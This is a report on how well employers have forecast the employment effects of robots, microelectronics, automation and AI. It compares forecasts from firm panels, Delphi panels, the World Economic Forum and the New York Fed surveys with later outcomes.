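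About 85% of plants gave a sensible set of answers on shipments, meaning that the probabilities added up to roughly 100% and the outcomes ran from low to high. The other 15% were smaller, less productive and paid lower wages. A study that drops unusable answers will therefore make employers in general look like better forecasters than they are. The published comparison of forecasts with results covers shipments, so it supports the findings on employment only indirectly.

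### Longer experience in Germany

The ifo survey in Germany has followed individual manufacturers for much longer, and its data for researchers go back to 1980. Born, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Firm expectations about production and prices*, used it to check findings from several countries and arrived at five regularities:

- Firms' errors are close to zero on average.
- Firms' forecasts beat simple rules, such as assuming no change or adjusting the last forecast for its error.
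- Larger and older firms forecast better.
- Errors are partly predictable from what the firm already knew about its own business.
- Expectations and errors vary more in recessions.

The first four fit the American evidence fairly well. The fifth is a reason to be cautious about that evidence, because the US employment results all come from years of economic growth, and the forecasts would probably have been less accurate in a recession.

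Born and colleagues report that German firms in the ifo survey rarely change their answers. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, more than 99% of firms changed their employment forecast from one round to the next. Much of the difference may come from the questions, because the ifo survey records only the direction of change.

The chapter also reports that firms overreact to news about themselves but underreact to news about the wider economy. The research behind this finding did not examine technology, but a technology that spreads through many industries produces both kinds of news. A manager might be too impressed by a successful trial at the firm and pay too little attention to what competitors are doing.

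### When plans change, employment follows

A manager can forecast accurately by extending a trend. It is more impressive if managers revise their plans after an unexpected event and employment then moves in the same direction. Groiss and Sondermann tested this in *Monetary policy and the rigidity of firm employment expectations*, a European Central Bank working paper, using ifo survey data from 2005 to 2024. For unexpected events, they used interest-rate announcements that surprised financial markets.

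The study compared firms that answered the survey in the two working days before an announcement with firms that answered in the two working days after. The two groups were similar except that only the second had heard the news. A surprise rise of a quarter of a percentage point lowered the balance of employment plans by about 13 points. A rise of that size is a useful unit for comparison, but it is unusually large, at about ten times the standard deviation of the surprises in the study.

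About three-quarters of the immediate drop came from fewer firms planning to add staff, and the rest from more firms planning to reduce staff. Over the following months, plans to reduce staff accounted for a growing share of the effect, and eventually for most of it. This is probably because a firm can cancel a vacancy at once, while dismissing people in Germany takes time and money.

Actual employment moved in the same direction. A year after a surprise of this size, the firms' employment growth was 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower. The fall was concentrated in firms that were already expecting to shrink before the announcement. Among firms that had expected to grow, it was small and could have been due to chance.

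The plans also helped predict employment apart from the surprises. Firms that expected to reduce staff had employment growth about 0.6 percentage points lower over the next year than firms expecting no change, and firms that expected to add staff had growth about 0.4 points higher. Leaving out the most extreme changes in employment shrank these gaps to about 0.4 and 0.2 points. The gaps are not trivial, given that the average firm grew by only 0.4% a year. However, the timing is imprecise because firms report their headcount to ifo only once a year.

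The evidence that firms adjust hiring before laying people off comes from their plans. Headcounts can't confirm it, because they fall by five whether a firm dismisses five workers or doesn't replace five who left. Even a plan to reduce staff need not involve dismissals. If firms respond to a new technology in the same order, counting layoffs would miss the early effects, and job vacancies would be a better measure.

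### Forecasting the familiar

The firms in these panels were usually forecasting one year ahead, and they had tracked the quantities involved for years. When the Atlanta Fed's researchers asked executives how they made their forecasts, the executives mentioned their sales history, talks with important customers, and trends in their industry and in government policy. A firm that has never used a technology has no comparable history of its effect on staffing. Customers can tell the firm how much they plan to order next year, but probably not how many people it will need once software does part of the work.

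Practice also helps managers less in forecasting how a new system will affect staffing than in forecasting headcount, because they can check only the headcount forecast a year later.

Averaging many firms' answers reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If a single firm's employment forecast typically misses by 15 points, a 2% effect can't be detected at that firm. Across 400 firms, independent misses largely cancel out, and the average would typically be off by only about 0.75 points, which is small enough for a 2% effect to show. The same panel has since answered questions about AI, and hundreds of executives may be relying on the same news reports and vendor claims. If they all overestimate the effect by three points, the average will be three points too high however many firms take part.

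## Employer expectations of robots and microelectronics, 1978 to 1990

In December 1978 a member of the British parliament asked how many jobs microprocessors would destroy and create by 1985 and 1990. John Golding, an employment minister, replied that it was "not possible to give detailed quantified forecasts", according to Hansard (1978), the parliamentary record.

In the early 1980s carmakers announced how many robots they planned to have by 1990, while robot manufacturers, stock analysts and academics forecast the number for the whole United States. They had less evidence to work from than the managers in the firm panels, because at the end of 1982 the country had only about 7,000 industrial robots, most of them machine arms that repeated a single programmed movement.

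Forecasting jobs from a forecast of robots requires estimating how many jobs each robot replaces, and then how recessions and imports will affect employment over the same period. The evidence is weaker for the first estimate than for the robot forecast, and weaker still for the second.

### General Motors' plans

The clearest employer plan came from General Motors, the largest American buyer of robots. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) reproduces the figures the company displayed at its technical centre in April 1982.

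| Year | Planned robots in use | Of which assembly robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 (actual) | 302 | 17 |
| 1983 | 2,300 | 675 |
| 1985 | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| 1988 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 1990 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

GM planned to install nearly two-thirds of the 14,000 robots after 1985. More than a third were for assembly, but in 1982 assembly robots existed mainly in laboratories and trials and did not yet work reliably in factories.

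For a few years GM was ahead of its 1982 plan. In 1985 its coordinator of robot purchasing expected the company to have about 10,000 robots in its plants or on order by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. He also said GM had raised an earlier estimate of 20,000 by 1990. Although the 10,000 included robots that had not arrived, the 1982 plan would probably have seemed too cautious at that point.

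US robot sales then fell from 6,748 in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986 as GM, which made up 40% of the market, reconsidered its plans, according to the trade news service Tech Monitor. GMFanuc, a robot maker that GM owned jointly with the Japanese firm Fanuc, lost $90 million of orders from carmakers, who blamed slow car sales and a shortage of cash. In 1985 its president set a goal of $500 million in sales by 1990. Its 1990 sales were $223 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991).

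No count of GM's robots in 1990 has been found, so its plans can only be compared with a rough guess. The United States had 37,000 robots in September 1991. If GM owned 40% of them, matching its share of the market in the mid-1980s, it had about 14,800. That would be close to its 1982 plan and far below its 1985 plan. The guess is probably too high, because GM cut its orders after 1985. A figure above 20,000 is hard to believe, because it would mean that GM owned more than half the robots in the country.

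If this is roughly right, GM's forecast got worse as the company gained experience. GM revised it in 1985, near the top of a buying boom, and the revision resembles the forecasts of managers in the Atlanta Fed's survey, who expected recent sales growth to last.

### How many robots the country had

Hunt and Hunt also collected other people's forecasts of how many robots the US would have in 1990. The Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association, expected 75,000 to 100,000. Sales forecasts by two brokerage analysts, Paul Aron and Laura Conigliaro, implied about 94,500 and 122,000. Joseph Engelberger, president of the leading American robot maker, forecast growth that implied 150,000.

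Another forecast of 150,000 came from a panel run by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers. It used the Delphi method, which puts the same questions to experts over several rounds to bring their answers closer together. The panel had 36 to 60 members, and up to 90% of them worked for companies that used robots. Of these forecasts, this one is therefore the closest to an employer survey, although members predicted the whole market and not their own firms' purchases.

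The table compares each forecast with the 37,000 robots of 1991.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 1990 | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | −13,000 to −63,000 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000 to 100,000 | −38,000 to −63,000 |
| Aron | about 94,500 | −57,500 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | −85,000 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | −113,000 |
| Delphi panel | 150,000 | −113,000 |

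Every forecast was too high, and the highest were about four times the actual number. That number comes from 1991, so the errors for the end of 1990 were probably slightly larger. The forecasts by robot users on the Delphi panel were no more accurate than the robot seller's.

Forecasts of yearly sales missed by even more. For 1990 they ranged from about 21,600 robots to 40,000. In the third quarter of that year the industry took orders for 1,236 robots, a rate of about 5,000 a year, according to the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a study by the US Commerce Department's export bureau (BXA). The total number of robots reflects only part of this miss because it includes all those bought during the boom, around 17,600 of them from 1984 to 1986 alone.

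The forecasters could have used several simple benchmarks in 1983. Each of these starts from 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and runs for eight years:

| Assumption | Robots at the end of 1990 |
| --- | --- |
| Sales stay at the 1981 level of 2,100 a year | 23,800 |
| Robots spread as fast as numerically controlled machine tools (15% a year) | 21,400 |
| Robots spread as fast as digital computers (25% a year) | 41,700 |
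| Robots keep growing as fast as in the 1970s (35% a year) | 77,200 |

The 1970s growth rate of about 35% a year comes from *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981), which puts the number of US robots at 200 in 1970 and 4,000 in 1980. Extending that trend gives a forecast much like the industry's own. But the trend started from a very small base, and 35% growth on 200 robots adds only 70.

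The benchmark based on computers was the most accurate, missing by fewer than 5,000, while the one based on machine tools would have been too low by over 15,000. The best benchmark is easier to identify in hindsight, but Hunt and Hunt had both comparisons at the time and used them to argue that factory technology spreads gradually. Even so, the bottom of their range required robots to spread slightly faster than computers had.

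### Where Hunt and Hunt's forecast went wrong

Hunt and Hunt built their forecast from separate estimates for five uses of robots, such as welding and painting, in the car industry and in the rest of manufacturing. For the low estimate, they assumed economic growth of 2% a year and high interest rates. For the high estimate, they assumed growth of 3.5% and falling rates. They did not assume a breakthrough in robot technology for either.

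The forecast for the car industry could start from employers' own plans, which added up to nearly 20,000 robots by 1990. Allowing for an error of about 25% in either direction gave a range of 15,000 to 25,000. Few other manufacturers had announced plans, so the range of 35,000 to 75,000 robots for the rest of industry relied much more on judgement.

The second range clearly failed. In a report for the US International Trade Commission, *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, Hogge and Cutchin (1983) put the car industry's share of installed robots at 50% to 60%. If the share was the same in 1991, carmakers had about 18,500 to 22,200 robots, close to what they had planned, and all other manufacturers had at most 18,500. Hunt and Hunt thought the car industry's share of the market was only about a quarter. That share would give carmakers about 9,000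 robots, well below their plans, and other manufacturers about 28,000. On either figure, the rest of industry fell short of even the low estimate.

The forecasters who made the lowest of the six forecasts warned that firms lacked engineers with robot experience and that user industries wanted an investment to pay for itself within two or three years. The robot was also only part of the expense, accounting for $55,000 of the $125,000 cost of a typical installation. Their forecast was the lowest partly because they took these obstacles seriously, but it was still too high.

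Hunt and Hunt's low estimate of 50,000 robots for 1990 was about four years too early. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reports that the trade association estimated 53,000 robots were at work in the United States by January 1995.

None of these counts is exact. For December 1980, Ayres and Miller list one estimate of 3,200 robots and another of 4,000. An error of that size in the 1991 count would account for little of the gap between the count and a forecast of 150,000, but it could account for more than half of the gap for a forecast of 50,000.

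Hogge and Cutchin found that robot manufacturers, expecting demand that never came, had raised their capacity from 1,264 robots a year in 1979 to 6,827 in 1983 and were using 48% of it. They still projected that US production would rise from 3,400 robots in 1984 to 22,000 in 1988, including a growing number of cheap educational models. Production almost certainly fell far short of that, because WardsAuto describes orders for 6,218 robots in the first nine months of 1994 as part of the best nine-month sales the industry had ever had.

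### From robots to jobs

The best-known estimate of the jobs at risk came from Ayres and Miller of Carnegie Mellon University. Hunt and Hunt describe their method. Ayres and Miller sent companies that used robots a list of 32 factory occupations and asked what share of the jobs in each occupation robots then on sale could take over, and what share future robots with basic sight or touch could take over. Sixteen companies replied. Ayres and Miller weighted the answers by company size, applied them to similar occupations outside the survey, and scaled the results up to all of American manufacturing.

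They concluded that existing robots could in theory replace about 1 million factory operators, and that robots with senses could replace 3 million of the 8 million then employed. They expected this to take at least 20 years. They also thought robots could conceivably replace almost all operators by 2025, but that date has passed and millions of people still work on American production lines.

Sixteen replies are very few for a conclusion about 8 million workers. But the question was what robots could do, so even a perfect sample would not have produced a forecast of job losses. A company might answer that robots could do 30% of its welding even if it had no intention of buying any. The 1 million figure therefore can't be checked against the number of jobs that disappeared by 1990.

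Most of the same companies expected to fit robots into their existing plants between 1980 and 1985 instead of building new plants around them, and they seem to have been right. Hogge and Cutchin found in 1983 that over 90% of the robots being installed worked alongside equipment that was 10 to 20 years old. The two findings come from different groups of firms, so the comparison is only rough.

Hunt and Hunt forecast that firms would buy 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990 and that these would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or about two per robot. They counted work that people would no longer do as eliminated jobs, but expected few layoffs because enough workers leave voluntarily each year. They expected the burden to fall on young people seeking work at factories that had stopped hiring.

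At two jobs per robot, the 37,000 robots of 1991 would have replaced about 74,000 jobs. This estimate uses the actual number of robots but keeps the forecast's two-to-one ratio, which nobody seems to have checked against what happened in the factories. The ratio would hold for a robot that replaced one worker on each of two shifts, but not for one that needed a technician beside it.

Some forecasts of the jobs that robots would create were far less accurate. Hunt and Hunt cite a forecast in *Newsweek* that 800,000 people would be making industrial robots in 1990. BXA counted 1,345 employees in the US robot industry in 1989. Neither this forecast nor the most alarming forecasts of job losses came from employers, although readers could easily have mistaken them for the industry's view.

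### What factories reported about microelectronics

Surveys of microelectronics are better evidence on jobs than surveys of robots, because employers that already used the technology reported how their staff numbers had changed. Microelectronics was also far more common than robots, because it covers any equipment controlled by chips.

In November 1982 Japan's Ministry of Labor surveyed about 10,000 manufacturing firms, nearly all those in the country with at least 100 workers. Bednarzik summarised the results for American readers in *The impact of microelectronics on employment* (1985). About 59% of the firms used microelectronic equipment. For each of these firms, the ministry compared the number of workers, excluding office staff, when the equipment arrived with the number a year earlier.

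In Britain, Jim Northcott and colleagues at the Policy Studies Institute surveyed about 1,200 factories in 1985, after similar surveys in 1981 and 1983. The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research copied their design as closely as it could and interviewed 387 factories by telephone in October and November 1986. *The Diffusion of Microelectronics through New Zealand Manufacturing* (Bowie and Bollard, 1987) reports both sets of results.

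| | Japan | Britain | New Zealand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period of the reported job change | Year before the equipment arrived to its arrival | 1983 to 1985 | 1984 to 1986 |
| Users reporting more jobs | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Users reporting fewer jobs | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Balance | −26 | −10 | −2 |
| Expected change in total jobs | None reported | 11% more, 16% fewer (1985 to 1987) | None reported |
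| Planned use | None reported | Products with chips to exceed half of output at 35% of product makers by 1987, up from 27% | 12% of process users to have robots by 1988, up from 3% |

In all three countries most users reported no change in jobs, and more reported a fall than a rise. The Japanese result looks much worse than the others partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Japanese figures compare headcounts before and after, so they include job losses caused by weak demand. The British and New Zealand surveys asked managers for the change due to microelectronics alone, so their figures depend on managers' judgement of what would have happened without it.

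Employer size also explains some of the difference. The Japanese survey left out firms with fewer than 100 workers, and large employers reported more cuts in both Japan and New Zealand. Among New Zealand factories with at least 200 workers, 13% reported more jobs and 23% reported fewer, a balance of −10 instead of −2. Because cuts were more common at large factories, the New Zealand balance may well understate the number of jobs lost.

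Only 0.4% of the Japanese firms using the equipment had dismissed workers or sought volunteers for early retirement. For each of these firms, about 75 others reported a smaller workforce. They mostly moved people to other work in the same plant or to associated facilities. A survey of layoffs alone would have found almost no effect.

All three results leave out firms that did not use microelectronics. Bowie and Bollard point out that a factory that adopts the technology may take customers from one that doesn't, causing the second factory to cut staff. The results also leave out jobs at the companies that make and repair the equipment. Adding up the users' answers would therefore not give the technology's effect on national employment, even if every answer were correct.

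### Expectations without results

The British survey comes closest to a test of employers' expectations, because it asked about both the past two years and the next two. Users expected the balance of job changes to improve from −10 in 1983–85 to −5 in 1985–87. Factories that put chips into their products expected it to go from −4 to +4, and those that used chips in their production processes expected it to go from −12 to −8.

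This may be the same optimism Ferber found among Illinois employers in the 1950s. It could also be a sensible forecast, since a factory may cut jobs when it installs new equipment and add some later as sales grow. Telling these two explanations apart would require the job changes the factories reported in 1987, but Bowie and Bollard's British figures stop in 1985.

Employers also expected their use of the technology to grow faster than it recently had. Among British factories that made products containing chips, the share for which these products were more than half of output was 28% in 1983 and 27% in 1985, but the factories expected it to reach 35% by 1987. In New Zealand, process users expected the share of them using robots to rise from 3% to 12% in two years, or from about seven factories to about 29. No follow-up from 1988 has been found, so this plan cannot be checked either.

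The New Zealand survey covered expected job changes only for particular groups of workers. Among factories that used microelectronics in production, 17% reported that it had increased their skilled shop-floor jobs and 6% that it had reduced them. For the next two years, 9% expected an increase and 5% a decrease. Unlike the British users, these factories expected the future effect to be less favourable than the past one, so employers in this period were not always optimistic about jobs.

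### What happened to total employment

Total employment figures can't make up for the missing follow-ups. The 74,000 jobs were less than 0.4% of the 20.5 million in American manufacturing in 1978. Hunt and Hunt calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1% a year would remove 4.6 million manufacturing jobs by 1990 if output stayed constant. Robots contributed only a small part of that productivity growth, and rising output normally offsets the job losses it causes.

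The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment similarly judged in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984) that changes in demand affect employment much more, and more quickly, than production technology does. Interest in automation had also grown during two recessions close together. An employer might lay off workers because sales had collapsed, then buy machines instead of rehiring all of them when sales recovered. In that case, both the recession and the machines contributed to the job losses.

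Firms tend to buy machines when business is good, which is also when they hire. Comparing robot purchases with employment year by year could therefore make robots appear to create jobs, even if each one replaced two workers. The recession of the early 1980s reduced both factory jobs and spending on robots. Hogge and Cutchin report that shipments of spot-welding robots, which went mostly to car plants, had fallen by 42% since 1981.

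Twenty years earlier, people had already blamed automation for job losses caused by a recession. Hunt and Hunt quote the writer Walter Buckingham, who said in 1961 that Detroit had 160,000 unemployed people who would probably never make cars again, partly because of automation. Employment in the car industry reached new records in the mid-1960s and an all-time high in 1978.

Some job losses did last, but they too had several causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1986) reported that American jobs in making colour televisions fell by half while output rose substantially. It attributed this to more foreign production, new designs with fewer parts to assemble, and automation. Chips had made those designs possible. An employer that forecast only the effect of new machines on its assembly line would have missed the jobs lost to the redesign, even though the machines and the redesign came from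 the same technology. A survey of television factories would also have missed the jobs at semiconductor makers, which had come to employ far more Americans than consumer electronics ever had.

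## Global employer surveys of automation since 2016

The microelectronics surveys of the 1980s recorded employers' forecasts but have no later results to compare them with. The World Economic Forum has run its survey for longer, publishing the first *Future of Jobs* report in January 2016 and a new edition every two or three years since. For each edition, the Forum asks large employers how their staff and the work they do will change over roughly the next five years, and several of these forecast periods have now ended.

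The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) draws on responses from 313 companies with more than 15 million employees in total. Most of the respondents were heads of human resources. The Forum warned that the changes respondents expected were "not foregone conclusions" but called them "reasonable forecasts", so it is fair to judge them against what happened.

### The share of tasks done by machines

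The most useful survey question for this purpose is what share of work tasks machines and algorithms do now, and what share they will do in a later year. In 2018, employers expected machines to match people's share by 2025, and they still expected this in 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020). *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) gives the exact share that respondents in 2020 expected machines to reach by 2025 as 47%. The last row of the table comes from *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025).

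| Edition | Machines' share when asked | Expected later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Under half of every type of task | About half by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly machines, 30% people and machines together, 47% mainly people | About a third each by 2030 |

The 2023 edition appeared halfway through the five years from 2020 to 2025. A straight-line rise from 33% to 47% would have brought the share to 40% by then, but employers put it at 34%, six points lower. A forecast of no change would have missed by one point.

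The forecast for 2025 could still have come true, but only if the share rose by 13 points in about two years, after rising by one point in two and a half.

In 2020, employers expected the share of work tasks done by machines to rise by 2.8 percentage points a year. In 2023, they lowered that forecast to 2 points a year. The actual gain between the two surveys was about 0.4 points a year, a seventh of the 2020 forecast. If the 2023 forecast were too high by the same ratio, the share in 2027 would be about 35%, rather than the 42% employers expected. However, this correction is based on a single interval, which ended just as generative AI was beginning to reach companies.

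The 2025 edition should have shown what happened to the 47%, since employers answered it between May and September 2024. But the question had changed. Earlier editions divided all tasks between people and machines, while the new one added a category for tasks that they do together. The old forecast therefore has no matching result:

- If all the shared tasks count as human work, machines did 22% of tasks, less than in 2020.
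- If half of them count as machine work, the share was 37%.
- If all of them do, it was 52%, and the forecast of parity from 2018 looks correct.

Reaching 47% would require employers to attribute 25 of the 30 points to machines. That seems unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. The forecast of 42% by 2027 has the same problem.

In the newest edition, employers expect to use AI in 79% of roles, according to *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026). A role could count towards the 79% even if AI did only one task in twenty, so the figure is closer to a measure of planned adoption than to a share of tasks, though it could easily be mistaken for the next figure in the series.

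### Why the share barely rose

The World Economic Forum suggested that "augmentation rather than automation" had taken place, with machines helping workers more than replacing them. This may be right, but the 2020 and 2023 answers don't show whether it is. An employer who has to choose between "human" and "machine" may still call drafting letters a human task after a clerk starts using software for it, which is augmentation. The employer would also answer "human" if it never bought the software, so the machine share could stay flat with or without augmentation.

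Augmentation may explain why the earlier forecast missed, but employers don't seem to expect it to account for most of the change by 2030. In the survey for the 2025 edition, they expected the share of tasks done mainly by people to fall by nearly 15 percentage points by that year. The World Economic Forum attributes about 82% of that fall to automation and 19% to people and machines working together (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

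The Forum also noted that the 2020 edition came out during lockdowns and remote working, when expectations of automation were high. The pandemic is a better excuse for the 2018 forecast, because respondents that year could not have foreseen it. Respondents in 2020 knew about the pandemic and still expected machines to do almost half of all tasks by 2025, though they may have misjudged how long the pandemic's effects would last.

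The survey is a repeated cross-section, so changes in its sample can also change the reported share of tasks done by machines. The 313 companies in the 2018 edition averaged about 48,000 employees each, while the 1,043 in the 2025 edition averaged about 13,500. Suppose machines do 40% of tasks at very large companies and 30% at smaller ones. If very large companies fell from half of the sample to a fifth, the reported average would fall from 35% to 32%, although no company had automated more or less.

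A one-point rise between two such surveys therefore can't be distinguished from no rise or from a rise of several points. The whole six-point shortfall is harder to explain this way, because with a ten-point gap between very large companies and the others, the share of very large companies would have to fall by 60 percentage points, for example from 80% to 20%.

The 2020 forecast of parity was "based on today's tasks", which may also explain some of the shortfall. Companies add new tasks, and people may do most of those at first. For example, a company might have 100 tasks in 2020, of which machines do 33. By 2023 machines do 40 of the 100, as planned, but the company has added 18 tasks that only people do. Machines now do 40 of 118 tasks, or 34%, so the forecast looks wrong even though it was correct for the original tasks. Adding 18 tasks for every 100 is a lot in two and a half years,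 so this probably explains only part of the gap.

All these figures are also executives' impressions, since nobody counted the tasks in 2020 or 2023. A head of human resources at a company with offices in ten countries is unlikely to know whether machines do 33% or 38% of its work, and may stop counting familiar software as a machine.

### From company answers to global totals

Newspapers quote the survey mostly for its job totals, such as 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created by 2025. The Forum calculated these totals rather than asking employers for them, and its method has changed over time.

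Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum in 2018 expected shrinking occupations to fall from 31% to 21% of their staff by 2022, and growing occupations to rise from 16% to 27%. The Forum estimated that the companies in the sample would lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. It then applied employers' answers to International Labour Organization figures for employment outside farming in 2018 and 2022, counting only the part it estimated to be in large firms. This gave a worldwide estimate of 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created, about 76 times the sample totals. The Forum described this as one of a range of estimates.

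In the 2020 survey, employers expected shrinking occupations to fall from 15.4% to 9% of their staff, a drop of 6.4 points, and emerging ones to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%, a gain of 5.7 points. Although the drop is larger than the gain, the World Economic Forum estimated that 12 million more jobs would emerge than disappear.

The likely explanation is that the total workforce was growing. If the Forum again applied the first share to current employment and the second to projected employment, the published totals imply a workforce of about 1,467 million people in 2020 and 1,566 million in 2025:

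displaced = 15.4% × 1,467 − 9% × 1,566 = 85 million

created = 13.5% × 1,566 − 7.8% × 1,467 = 97 million

These two workforce figures are calculated backwards from the totals, but the growth they imply, 1.3% a year, is plausible. With no workforce growth, the same employer answers would give about 94 million jobs displaced and 84 million created, a net loss of about 10 million instead of a net gain of 12 million. If this reconstruction is right, the reported net gain came from projected growth in the world's workforce, not from what employers said about their own staff.

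By the 2025 edition the calculation ran occupation by occupation. The World Economic Forum describes roughly these steps:

1. Survey partners approach companies with at least 500 employees.
2. Each company sorts occupations into four groups, with up to five in each: main occupations that will grow, main ones that will shrink, main ones that will stay stable, and small but strategically important ones that will grow.
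3. The company estimates what share of its staff each group makes up and how much the growing and shrinking groups will change by 2030.
4. For each occupation, the Forum averages the answers of the companies that listed it, counting "stable" as zero.
5. It multiplies this average by the ILO's estimate of how many employees the occupation has worldwide, and adds up the results.

Suppose 100 companies list cashiers. Sixty expect to cut cashier jobs by 20%, thirty expect no change and ten expect growth of 10%. Leaving aside some extra weighting, the average is a cut of 11%. If the world had 50 million cashiers, the forecast would be 5.5 million fewer. That forecast would also cover cashiers at shops with three employees, which the survey did not include.

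The ILO's data by occupation leave out China, so the Forum assumed that China has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world. The Forum also had enough survey answers only for occupations that employ 1.18 billion of an estimated 2.76 billion employees. It presents the 170 million jobs to be created by 2030 as 14% of total employment, but they are 14% of the 1.18 billion and about 6% of all employees.

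Farmworkers accounted for 35 million of the 78 million net new jobs expected in the 2025 edition. There are more than 200 million farmworkers, and many presumably work for employers much smaller than those in the survey. Two years later, the expected gain for agricultural workers was 12 million. The two categories may not match exactly, but a fall that large shows how heavily the totals depend on a few large occupations where the survey is probably weakest.

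### Why nobody can check the 85 million

The forecast was that 85 million jobs would be displaced by 2025. The World Economic Forum reports that global unemployment was 4.9% at the start of that year, the lowest since 1991. That rate is equally consistent with machines having displaced 85 million jobs while employers created 97 million others, and with machines having displaced hardly any.

Employment statistics can't separate jobs lost to machines from jobs lost to weak sales or the pandemic. The 2020 totals also covered only 15 industries in 26 economies, so they shouldn't be compared with global employment even if the cause of every job loss were known.

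Comparing totals between editions is no more reliable. The 85 million were jobs displaced by a new division of labour between people and machines. The 92 million in the 2025 edition also include jobs lost to ageing populations, slow growth, trade restrictions and climate policy. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), which draws on more than 1,500 companies, includes the same causes in the 128 million jobs that employers expect to lose by 2032. The rise from 85 to 128 million is therefore not evidence that employers expect more automation.

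The part attributed to AI is much smaller. In the 2025 edition, AI and information processing was expected to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. In the 2027 edition, the figures for AI are about 19 million created and 18 million displaced, for a net gain of 0.4 million. Employers now seem to expect AI to move more people between jobs, with almost no effect on the total number of jobs. A day after publication, the Indian news agency IANS attributed the entire total to AI in its headline, *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026), although AI accounts for about 9% of the jobs created and 14% of those displaced.

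In the World Economic Forum's 2018 survey, half of the companies expected automation to reduce their full-time workforce to some extent by 2022. In 2020, 43% expected to cut staff as they adopted more technology and 34% expected to add staff, a balance of −9 percentage points. The wording changed again for the 2025 edition, in which 41% expected to cut staff because workers' skills had become obsolete. Checking these expectations would require following the same companies over time, but the survey's sample changes from edition to edition. Under Manski's assumptions, the 50% from 2018 would be compatible with anything from 25% to 75% of companies cutting staff.

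### Which occupations grow and which shrink

The forecasts for named occupations are the easiest to test, because many governments count how many people work in each. In 2018, employers expected fewer data entry clerks, payroll clerks, secretaries, auditors, bank tellers and cashiers by 2022, and more software developers, data analysts, customer service workers and sales and marketing professionals. The 2020 list of occupations expected to shrink was largely the same.

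The World Economic Forum described the expected decline of tellers and cashiers as a continuation of trends that cash machines and self-checkouts had already started. A naive forecast that extended those trends would predict the same decline, so getting the direction right would not be enough to show foresight.

Official counts also cover small employers, while the survey covers mostly large ones. If supermarkets cut cashiers while small shops hire them, the surveyed employers could forecast their own staffing correctly but still be wrong about the country. Some of the growing occupations are hard to find in official statistics. A government may count software developers but have no separate category for "digital transformation specialists", and many people in a new occupation did similar work under an older title.

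Changes between editions are more informative than the occupations that appear every time. In 2023 employers expected moderate growth in graphic designer jobs. In the 2025 edition graphic designers were just outside the ten fastest-declining occupations, which the World Economic Forum thought might reflect generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work. The first forecast runs to 2027 and the second to 2030, so both can come true only if employment rises and then falls. Employers reversed this five-year forecast in less than two years, which suggests they follow the news about AI closely. It also means that a five-year forecast made just before a large change in the technology may soon be out of date.

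The 2027 edition adds sharper forecasts of the same kind. According to Gibson, employers expect 22% fewer web developers and 16% fewer software testers by 2032, but rapid growth in full-stack engineers, who build both the visible part of a website and the systems behind it. A company could cause part of this change by giving its web developers a new job title. An official count would then show the predicted fall in web developers even if the same people still did much the same work.

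## AI workforce plans compared with what firms later reported

Most of the World Economic Forum's five-year forecasts have no later results to compare them with. A few AI surveys allow a closer check, because they asked employers how AI would affect their staff over the next six or twelve months and later asked how it had affected them. The New York Fed's surveys are the most detailed. The consulting firms PwC and McKinsey have each published at least one forecast with a later result, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has published part of a comparison.

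In all of these surveys the results are respondents' own judgements of what AI caused, not payroll records.

### The New York Fed's August surveys

Each August since 2024, the New York Fed has added questions about AI to its monthly surveys of manufacturers and service firms. It asks whether firms used AI in the past six months and whether, as a result, they laid people off, hired fewer than they otherwise would have, hired extra people to work with AI, or retrained existing staff. In 2024 and 2025 it also asked what firms expected to do over the next six months.

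The table is in chronological order, so each plan appears between what firms reported when they made it and what they reported a year later. The figures come from the New York Fed's *AI and the Labor Market* (2024) and its 2025 and 2026 articles. Results are percentages of the firms that use AI, and plans are percentages of the firms that plan to use it.

| | Reported, 2024 | Planned, 2024 | Reported, 2025 | Planned, 2025 | Reported, 2026 |
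| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Service firms** | | | | | |
| Layoffs | 10 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| Reduced hiring | not asked | not asked | 12 | nearly 25 | about 15 |
| Extra hiring | 5 | 19 | 11 | 10 to 15 | about 13 |
| Retraining | 24 | 53 | just over 33 | nearly 50 | just over 33 |
| **Manufacturers** | | | | | |
| Layoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced hiring | not asked | not asked | 0 | nearly 10 | a handful of firms |
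| Extra hiring | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 to 15 | 0 |
| Retraining | 31 | 47 | 14 | nearly 50 | more than 20 |

In 2024, 12% of service firms that planned to use AI expected to lay people off because of it. A year later, 1% of service firms using AI said they had. Service firms made almost the same forecast in 2025, and 4% later reported layoffs. When the New York Fed published the 2025 forecast, it warned that about the same share had expected layoffs a year earlier and very few had made them.

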